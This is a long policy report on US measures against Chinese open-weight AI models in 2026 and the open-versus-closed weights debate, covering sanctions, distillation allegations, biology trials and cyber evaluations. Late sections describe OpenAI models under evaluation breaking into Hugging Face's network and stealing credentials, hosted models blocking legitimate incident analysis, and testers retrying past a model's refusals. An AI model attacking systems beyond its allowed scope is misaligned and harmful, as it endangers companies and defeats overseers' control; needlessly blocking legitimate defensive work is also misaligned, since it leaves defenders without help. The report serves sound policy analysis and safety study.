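On 23 November 2026, the department added Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, to the list. It cited a "significant risk" that Apex was or could become involved in chip smuggling, which Alibaba denies, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. The listing did not concern Alibaba's Qwen models, which Americans could still download.

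The effect of a cloud ban would depend on its wording. If it only forbade American cloud providers from doing business with Chinese developers, a provider could argue that it may still serve a model it had downloaded under a free licence. Liability for hosting a model would be harder to escape, because it would apply regardless of the provider's relationship with the developer.

None of these measures would do much to stop a person from running a small Qwen model on a laptop, because officials would first have to find out that the copy exists. A large company is easier to police because it has auditors, suppliers and employees who may report what it runs, and it has more to lose if they do.

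### The order against DeepSeek

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian agencies on 24 July 2026 to stop buying DeepSeek products and to remove them from their systems. The public notice appeared only on 20 October, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Agencies can request exceptions, and the secretary must review the order every year. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence have issued their own orders. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) explains that the civilian order is broader because it also covers products that other companies developed using DeepSeek's models.

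Many government suppliers must now check whether they or their subcontractors provided such a product or used one while carrying out a civilian contract. If they find one, they must report it within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

The civilian order applies to third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", but it is unclear what that phrase covers. For example, a supplier could fine-tune an American model on answers from DeepSeek-R1, as DeepSeek's licence allows. The finished model would contain none of DeepSeek's weights, but the supplier would have used DeepSeek to make it. A cautious lawyer would probably advise against selling it to an agency.

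Most of Mullin's stated reasons concern DeepSeek's own app and hosted service, which collect personal information and send prompts to servers in China, where the government has wide access to company data. An agency that ran the weights on its own isolated server would not send DeepSeek anything. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), Mullin also warned that the models themselves might contain malware, but he cited research on flaws in the company's iPhone app. Those flaws are not evidence of malware in the weights. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that some of the privacy concerns would also apply to American models.

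The order names no other Chinese developer. In September, Reuters had reported that a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. The law firm Steptoe nevertheless expects the order to have a wider effect. Its *Sanctions Update* (2026) suggests that technology companies hoping for government work may avoid DeepSeek's models for any purpose, and that the precedent could put them off other Chinese models too.

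### Corporate lawyers and disclosure

A company may stop using a model that is still legal. Suppose a Chinese model saves a company $2 million a year, and the company makes $60 million a year in profit from government contracts. If its lawyers see a 5 per cent chance that using the model will lose it those contracts, the expected loss is $3 million, more than the saving. A start-up with no government customers would keep using the model.

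Dean Ball, whom The Decoder identifies as an OpenAI strategist, predicted that officials would use this kind of uncertainty in place of a ban. They could create enough regulatory risk, he wrote, that "every regulated enterprise backs off". But he thought the approach had a limit, because start-ups would turn to less reputable hosts if large cloud companies stopped serving Chinese models.

The disclosure plan would also use publicity. The Treasury Department and the White House science office discussed requiring companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a November Reuters report in The Straits Times. Officials hoped to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the plan was gaining support or would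 become a formal rule.

Congress has already used publicity this way. Two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI. They wrote to Airbnb, whose customer-service agent uses Qwen; to DoorDash, which sends some internal tasks to Kimi; and to Anysphere, whose coding tool Cursor includes Composer 2, a model built on a version of Kimi.

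A disclosure rule for Chinese models would need to specify whether it covers models derived from them. Cursor's Composer 2 began as Kimi, but Anysphere changed the weights through its own training, and a company using Composer 2 might not know its origin. The rule would miss such products if it covered only unmodified Chinese models, but extending it to every derived model would make companies trace the history of each model they buy.

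Airbnb said it used only a few Chinese models and ran them through approved providers in the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. This addresses the concern about data going to China, but it also makes Airbnb dependent on hosts the American government can regulate. Airbnb therefore has less protection from such regulation than a company that runs its own copy on its own machines.

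### Hugging Face and the clouds

*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) announced on 3 September that Nvidia would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. It reported that more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would keep hosting open models from every developer and would not require customers to use Nvidia's chips.

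Nvidia had not completed its purchase of Hugging Face by late November. The Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution channel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face AI*, which gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date. Huang resigned in November. In response, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, pledged to keep supporting open-source AI whoever ran Nvidia, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026). Huang was out of the job only briefly, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*.

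The purchase could make Hugging Face easier for Washington to pressure, because Nvidia needs export licences for some of its most valuable products. In April 2025 the Commerce Department sent Nvidia a private letter requiring a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. The risk of similar losses gives Nvidia a strong reason to cooperate if officials ask it to remove a model. But Nvidia also has an unusually strong commercial reason to keep Chinese weights available, because it profits when more people run models on their own chips.

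If Hugging Face removed K3, people could still get the model from Chinese hosting sites or through torrents, as they did with the first LLaMA model. They would then need to check that nobody had tampered with the file. A common way is to use a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one of K3's weights would almost certainly change the hash. A user who had recorded the original hash, or found it in a trusted place, could compare it with the new copy's hash.

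Removal would therefore cause more trouble for a business than for a determined hobbyist. Company software often fetches models from Hugging Face automatically, and security departments may forbid files from unknown sources. New users would also find it harder to discover models and compare fine-tuned versions.

Cloud providers are a stronger point of control for very large models, because few users own a server that can run one. If every American cloud provider refused to run K3, a small company with a copy of the model might have no practical way to use it except by renting machines abroad. A small Qwen model would be much less affected, because it can run on a laptop.

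### The distillation dispute

American officials based their case for sanctions mainly on distillation, rather than on hacking risks or the low prices of Chinese models. They alleged that Chinese companies had trained their models on the answers of American ones without permission. Developers often distil their own models, and some let others do it, but the dispute is about companies that collected answers from closed models whose terms forbid such use.

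Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of large distillation campaigns earlier in 2026, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. In April, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused China of stealing from American laboratories on an "industrial scale". After K3's launch in July, he alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model. Bessent then threatened sanctions and Entity List designations.

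In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allege that Moonshot used "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3, and that Alibaba distilled several Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its own models' software engineering and customer service.

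The agencies name models, dates and skills, but outsiders would need account records to check the allegations, and some of the dates conflict with the models' release dates. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but OpenAI did not launch GPT-5 until that August, and Anthropic did not launch Sonnet 4.5 until September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but in that case the period they give is wrong.

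Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published under the Apache 2.0 licence, so training on its answers is not theft in any ordinary sense.

The claim about K3 could be true, but Moonshot had little time. Anthropic had offered Fable 5 for only a few days before it switched the model off on 12 June, and it began restoring access on 1 July. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, so it could have collected answers from Fable 5 for about three weeks at most. Those answers would have come too late to shape most of K3's pre-training, though a company could use them in the final stages of fine-tuning.

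The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, but this claim is difficult to judge from the total they give. If one company had collected 10 billion tokens, that would equal only 0.03 per cent of the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. The comparison understates the value of the answers, because fine-tuning needs far less text than pre-training and good worked solutions are expensive to produce. Even so, it suggests that distillation supplemented the companies' own large training efforts rather than replacing them.

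Moonshot had not responded to Kratsios' accusation by 23 July, according to CFi.CN's *Moonshot遭美指控窃取AI模型 财政部威胁制裁* (2026). The same article reports that he also accused the company of obtaining restricted Nvidia servers for training. China's Ministry of Commerce, answering for the industry, attributes the companies' progress to sustained investment in research. American companies have also trained models on each other's output. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had done so with OpenAI's.

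Distillation became the legal ground for punishing Chinese developers because American law already penalizes stealing technology. Bessent argued that releasing a model as open source does not give a company permission to take American intellectual property. The argument also lets officials punish these developers without opposing open weights in general, which the administration has a policy of promoting.

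A loose precedent followed on 19 October, when the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. It was the first time the government had used the act against Chinese entities. The five were connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted in January of stealing thousands of pages of confidential documents about Google's AI technology. The act applies to significant theft of *trade secrets*, and Google had kept those documents secret.

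A distillation case would be harder to fit under that act. Anthropic sells its models' answers to customers, so those answers are not secret, and a customer who breaks the terms of use may only have broken a contract. The government could reply that Moonshot used deception to get access and that the answers revealed skills Anthropic was trying to protect. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could also lead to restrictions on models that developers built independently. If official suspicion alone scares off customers, a developer may never get the chance to prove that its model is original.

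China has prepared a response. On 26 October its Ministry of Commerce proposed rules for punishing foreign companies that steal Chinese trade secrets and threaten national interests. The penalties could include bans on trade, new investment and entry to China, according to a later edition of Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026).

### Who depends on Chinese models

By several counts, Chinese open-weight models have become widely used, including in the United States. Each count measures something different. The National Law Review compiled most of the figures below in July 2026.

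| Measure | Figure | What the count can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed through OpenRouter, mid-2026 | About 61 per cent went to Chinese models | Leaves out direct use of ChatGPT or Claude and models run privately |
| Most-used models on OpenRouter, October 2026 | The top three were Chinese | Counts tokens, so a few heavy users can move the ranking |
| Downloads of Qwen models, by mid-2026 | More than one billion | One server may download the same model many times |
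| New derivative models on Hugging Face, mid-2026 | About 40 per cent used Qwen as their base | Many derivatives have few or no users |

OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can switch easily between models, so they probably care more about price than the average business does. Its 61 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the Chinese share of all AI use, but it does show that Chinese models win much of the business when switching is easy. Private use of downloaded weights, which marketplaces cannot track, would add to the Chinese total.

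The derivative count is better evidence of dependence. A developer who builds on Qwen has adapted data, tests and software to it, and would have to redo some of that work to switch models. American open-weight alternatives exist, including Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam. Researchers would be affected too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

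### Macron's switch

The Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. At a lunch during the G7 summit that month, President Emmanuel Macron warned President Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI that an American government able to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt both the economies that depend on American AI and the companies that sell it.

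Downloaded Chinese weights offer some protection from that risk, and several national projects have built on them. Singapore moved its main national model, SEA-LION, to a base from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and the United Arab Emirates built its reasoning model K2 Think on Qwen. Both countries can keep those versions whatever the US or Chinese government decides. But they depend on Alibaba continuing to publish if they want a better base model, and under China's proposed rules the company's largest releases would need an export licence.

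American pressure could affect these projects as well. An American rule against hosting Chinese models would have little effect on SEA-LION if Singapore ran it on its own computers, but might force it to move if Singapore rented the computers from an American cloud company. Projects built on American models are also exposed to American pressure, and they make up more than a third of the national projects that start from open weights.

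Building a model independently is expensive, and few countries have the means. The National Law Review estimates that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI, and most other national programmes still need Nvidia's chips. South Korea has insisted on more independence than most. It reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national AI programme because Naver used pre-trained components it had not developed itself.

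## Do open weights add more danger than protection?

The answer depends on what the model can do. Nobody has shown that open-weight models add much danger when people use them for writing, ordinary programming or most research. Hacking is a harder case because in July 2026, days before Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights, government testers found that the model could sometimes attack a weakly defended network without human help. In biology, the largest public laboratory trial found only a small and uncertain benefit for beginners, but it used models from mid-2025.

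### The case for control

People who want developers to withhold some weights usually argue from four premises:

1. A developer cannot undo a release.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
3. Nobody can monitor what people do with their own copies.
4. Some capabilities help attackers more than defenders.

If a model has such a capability to a dangerous degree, they conclude, its developer should not publish the weights.

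Few people dispute the premises about release, safeguards and monitoring. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) accept all three in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, although several of the 25 authors worked at organisations that publish open models, including Meta and EleutherAI. But they add that companies hosting open models know which models they are running, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. Most users of a model as large as K3 need such a host, but a state or a well-funded criminal group could run it privately.

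A company that offers hosted access to a model can train it to refuse harmful requests, screen requests and answers with separate programs, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. If the company publishes the weights, only the refusal training stays with them, and AISI notes that users can often reverse that training easily by modifying the weights.

Sometimes people don't need to get around a model's safeguards, because it doesn't refuse the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI gave it, even when the testers used well-known tricks to get around refusals. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software flaws without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task,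 AISI simply tried again.

The premises about release, safeguards and monitoring are equally true of a model that can only write poems. The case for control therefore also requires that some capabilities favour attackers and that publishing the weights would give attackers something they do not already have. Supporters often leave the second claim unstated.

### The case for openness

Supporters of open weights argue that outsiders can inspect the models, that people can defend themselves without a provider's permission, that competition keeps developers in check, and that no single failure can affect everyone.

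CAISI did not need Z.ai's help to inspect GLM-5.2, because it downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers. To measure the full abilities of closed American models, it had to use versions with some safeguards switched off, which normally requires the developer's cooperation. Kapoor and colleagues add that closed developers regularly retire old models, which makes it impossible to repeat experiments on them. But they warn that weights are not enough for some research. To find out where a model's bias comes from, for example, researchers need the training data, which most developers keep private.

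Permission matters in security work because an analyst investigating an attack has to handle real attack code. A hosted provider may not be able to tell the analyst from an attacker and may block both.

Competition lets customers leave a provider whose model is unreliable or too restrictive. On 22 July 2026, a group representing more than 200 start-ups told the administration that restricting foreign models could give the AI giants a monopoly, according to *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* in The Indian Express. But competition may lead developers to test models less before release, so its overall effect on safety is unclear.

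Depending on a few closed models is risky because one breach, fault or government order can affect all their users, as Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 did in June. Kapoor and colleagues compare this risk to Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that exposed computers around the world because so many used Intel or ARM-based chips. Open weights reduce the risk only if people use different models. A large share of the derivative models on Hugging Face start from Alibaba's Qwen, so many of them could inherit a hidden flaw in it. Alibaba could publish a corrected version but could not repair other people's copies.

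### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's answer

The two sides argued in public in July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, originally signed Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Google and OpenAI joined that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories on 2 August. Microsoft (2026) reported more than 270 on 3 August, but Anthropic had not signed.

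Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website.

| Subject | The letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Organisations can build on models they could not afford to train | Agrees |
| Competition | Open weights keep a few companies from taking most of the gains | Agrees for at least some uses |
| Customer control | Customers control their data and avoid dependence on one provider | Agrees |
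| Loss of control after release | A real risk, but not a reason for a ban | A reason open models may be riskier than closed ones |
| Safeguards | Many outsiders can find faults and develop protections | Openness does not necessarily make this easier |
| Attack and defence | Broad access strengthens defenders | The opposite is at least as likely |
| Concentration | A few closed models are single points of failure | Does not respond |
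| Ban on open weights | Opposes it | Opposes it, but wants mandatory testing of capable models, open or closed |

They agree on more than their public quarrel suggested. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the criminals misusing them.

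Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. The most dangerous model, he writes, might be one that developers train in secret for the Chinese army and security services. He therefore considers it more important to keep advanced chips out of China than to restrict open weights. Critics reply that cutting off American chips mainly helps China's own chip industry grow, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

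The signatories' argument about safeguards relies on the history of open-source software, where anyone can read the code and report a fault. The comparison works well for accidental faults. If an outsider finds that a model gives wrong medical advice, the developer can train a better version, and hospitals will want to switch to it. But the comparison works badly for safeguards against misuse, because attackers do not want them and can keep using an old copy or remove the new protection.

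The signatories also argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the weights must be public, because defenders could use hosted models. The signatories would also need evidence that providers turn away legitimate defenders.

Amodei's main counterexample is biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines. This is a prediction about future models, and he presents it as a question for testing to settle.

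The sharpest disagreement is over what evidence a government needs before it acts. The letter's signatories favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants models tested for dangerous abilities before release. For a hosted model, a government could wait for signs of harm and then order the provider to withdraw it. With open weights, such an order may come too late. The two sides could agree if the signatories accepted a convincing pre-release test as a demonstration of harm, but the signatories do not say whether they would.

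As in the lobbying over Chinese models, both sides had money at stake. Axios reported that David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business, and Amodei acknowledges that a ban would have shielded American AI companies from competition. The claims may still be true, but these interests are a reason to check them against independent evidence.

### The marginal-risk test

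Kapoor and colleagues proposed a test of marginal risk, the concept on which the NTIA based its 2024 advice. They apply it only to intentional misuse. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the six steps of their test. Applied to a model that is good at hacking, they might look like this:

1. **Specify the threat.** Criminals with little skill use the model to break into small companies' networks.
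2. **Estimate the existing risk.** How often do they succeed with the tools they have now?
3. **Examine existing defences.** How much do software updates, monitoring and the police already prevent?
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** How much more often would the criminals succeed with the new weights?
5. **Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against.** Could companies use the same model to find and fix their own flaws?
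6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.**

In its simplest form, the calculation is

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose criminals attack companies 1,000 times a year, 2 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If releasing a model's weights raises the success rate to 3 per cent, the harm rises to $150 million, so the marginal risk is $50 million a year. But if defenders make better use of the model than the criminals do and the success rate falls to 1.5 per cent, the harm drops to $75 million. The marginal risk is then minus $25 million a year, which means the release has made companies safer.

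In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to studies of seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons. They found that most of the studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. Researchers had disagreed partly because they looked at different steps of the same misuse. For example, one might measure how well a model writes scam emails, while another tests whether email filters would stop them.

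The test has a weakness when developers publish one model after another, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose four releases each raise attackers' success rate by half a percentage point, together taking it from 2 to 4 per cent. Each developer could truthfully say its model added little, even though the four releases doubled the rate. A company that publishes just after a rival has released an equally capable model adds almost no danger, so it would pass the test even if the first release was a serious mistake. A government therefore needs to estimate the effect of the whole series as well as that of each new model.

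### gpt-oss and the laboratory trial

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's August 2025 study, compared the deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss with closed and open models. OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. It also trained the model on capture-the-flag hacking contests, in which competitors break into a program to find a hidden piece of text.

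The modified model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high risk. It was only slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI used these results in deciding to release gpt-oss.

The method is sound because attackers can also modify a model. But the company was judging its own product, and a determined attacker might later find better training methods. The results also apply only to gpt-oss, which other open-weight models soon overtook.

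OpenAI's study could not show whether a person would succeed in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI models. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions, which makes the trial more relevant to open weights.

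Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that is common in gene therapy. They received only safety training and a short course on using AI models, and they had to work out which materials they needed.

The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). More people with AI managed to grow cells, 69 per cent against 55, but the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was statistically significant, at 80 per cent against 63.

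The group with AI also tended to get further before failing. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial benefit.

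In the chat records, AI gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task it often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which may be why it did not help more. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Even if ten people with AI had succeeded, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The trial also shows little about trained biologists, who might be better at spotting wrong answers and asking useful questions.

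The models in the trial were also older than the best open-weight models of 2026, such as GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated on par with a closed model released four months after the trial ended. The trial is therefore good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not give beginners the skills of virologists, but weak evidence about the models people can download now.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

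If users can remove refusals, a developer could try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025). They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens.

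The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose developers had tried to remove the knowledge afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool.

Filtering also keeps the knowledge from vaccine researchers. A developer that wanted one version for them and another for the public would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a project by the research company AE Studio with Anthropic, describes a way to get both versions from one trained model. The researchers add small modules to the network, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the rest of the network learns from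 only some of them or none. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of the model's knowledge of virology. A developer could keep the complete model for approved users and publish a version without the module.

To measure what is left, Roland and colleagues compare the reduced model with an ordinary one that trained on everything:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to predict the subject equally well ÷ its full training

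A ratio of 1 means that the model is missing nothing about the topic, and 0 means that it learned nothing useful about it. In a small experiment with children's stories, the ratio for one deleted topic was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without stories on that topic. Both ratios are far above zero because a model that has learned ordinary English can predict much of any story.

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters on real text about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. At every size, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, and both methods worked better in larger models. Modules worked clearly better than filtering when the training data was badly labelled. When only half the data was labelled, the ratio for the deleted subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, because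 the filter let the unlabelled material through.

Amodei cites this research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, but the method is far from ready for a model like K3. The largest model in the experiments had less than 0.2 per cent as many parameters as K3. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the deleted knowledge with only about half a million tokens, and they expect a determined attacker with more data to recover part of it. They measured how well the models predicted text and did not test what people could do with them. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used the method in any of its production models and may never do so.

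Other researchers are trying to make the removed knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and also trained the model to get worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with a model trained on unfiltered data, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as one trained with filtering alone. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a method for mixture-of-experts models in which the developer adds new experts to a finished model, moves the dangerous knowledge into them and deletes them before release.

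These methods probably suit biology better than hacking. Specialised facts about dangerous viruses are a small part of what a model learns, so a developer can remove many of them without much effect on the model's other uses. But finding a security flaw takes much the same skill as fixing one, and a model without that skill would be worse at coding. Roland and colleagues warn that perhaps no method can separate abilities that overlap so much.

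### How well open models can hack

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports results from a small set of tests. On ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, K3 scored 32 per cent. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, slightly more than in CAISI's own assessment. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the victim's computer. The best American models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

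The institutes also tested K3 on the 32-step simulated network attack that AISI had used on GLM-5.2. On average, K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody tells it to and gives it initial access.

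One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, the failed attempts might alert the security team before one succeeded.

The comparison with American models probably understates K3's value to criminals. The institutes switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get versions with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal may therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger hosted model that refuses, unless he gets around the refusals.

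Open models can also be much cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. V4-Pro made less progress, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Defenders pay the same lower prices when they search their own systems for flaws.

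The same skills make open-weight models useful to defenders. In tests by two security companies, GLM-5.2 did as well as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, Axios reported. Graphistry, one of the companies, said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for advanced security work.

### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

In July 2026, an AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's internal network over a weekend. It uploaded a malicious dataset that let it run code on one of the company's machines. It then stole passwords and other credentials and moved into several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's security team used AI to work out what had happened.

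The team had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. It first tried to analyse the log with closed models through their commercial interfaces, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The blocked models were Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

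On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) linked the break-in to one of its own model evaluations. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies the attackers as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. So closed American models had attacked an American company, which then used a Chinese open model to investigate.

The case confirms that safeguards on hosted models sometimes block legitimate defenders in an emergency. It also supports the signatories' warning that closed models can fail, because keeping the weights private did not contain these two models. American lawmakers responded by proposing a law requiring a "kill switch" for AI models, according to AsiaOne (2026). A developer could build a kill switch into a hosted service but could not use one to stop a copy of GLM-5.2 on somebody else's computer.

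According to Fortune (2026), Sacks argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle, because "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security". Hugging Face wrote, more cautiously, that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. That restraint makes its account more credible, since its business is hosting open models and it had a reason to exaggerate. SANS, a security-training organisation, likewise concluded that the leading closed models are usually the best but that a local one sometimes makes more sense.

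One incident cannot show how often this happens, or whether open weights prevent more attacks than they enable. The providers might have solved the problem by approving Hugging Face's security team in advance. Analysing a log is also easier for an older model than finding unknown flaws before an attacker does, and a few months' lag could matter more in the search for flaws.

### What the evidence supports, and why the lag matters

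The evidence does not support controls on ordinary writing, coding and research models. Nobody has shown that these models give attackers much they did not already have, although developers cannot recall the models or monitor their private use.

K3 is harder to judge. It can carry out some attacks that once needed a skilled person, and its safeguards do little to prevent them, so publishing it probably added some danger. It is unknown whether it helped attackers more than defenders. The weakly defended companies that K3 could attack are also the least likely to use a model to check their own systems, but many of them could protect themselves with ordinary software updates.

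The case for withholding weights is much stronger for a model that can reliably build complete attacks on a modern browser, as the best closed models did for about half the flaws in the joint test. In biology, all four premises would probably hold for a model that could guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that mid-2025 models could not do this, but there is no comparable evidence for the best models of 2026.

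The short release lag weakens the case for a ban by one country. Suppose the United States forbids a company to publish a dangerous model in April, and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable one in October. The American ban has delayed attackers by six months, but American defenders have also gone without the open model for that time. The delay may still be worthwhile, but only if defenders use it to prepare.

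The lag is also a poor reason to feel safe. A model can do damage without being among the best, and K3 completed the simulated attack despite being far behind the best American models. If open models stay four to seven months behind, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model in January could be free to download by summer.

AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. Several months can be enough to find and fix many of the software flaws that the next open-weight model will be able to exploit, although some companies will be slow to install the updates. The same few months would make little difference against a new biological virus if Amodei is right that defences take years.

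## What lies between free release and prohibition?

A government that wants neither free release nor a ban can require notice, testing or a delay before a developer publishes weights. It can also leave publication unrestricted and fund open models itself. The restrictions differ most in whether anyone can refuse a release. Requiring notice places little burden on developers but cannot stop a dangerous model. Testing can stop one if the testers have the power to refuse its release, though small developers would need an exemption because they could not afford the tests.

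| Arrangement | Who can refuse | Published test | Time | Cost to a small developer or university | Users' part in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Nobody | None needed | A form, plus any waiting period | Very low | None |
| Mandatory testing | An agency, or nobody if the results are only advisory | Proposed, not agreed | Weeks | High without an exemption | Comments on draft tests, if the agency invites them |
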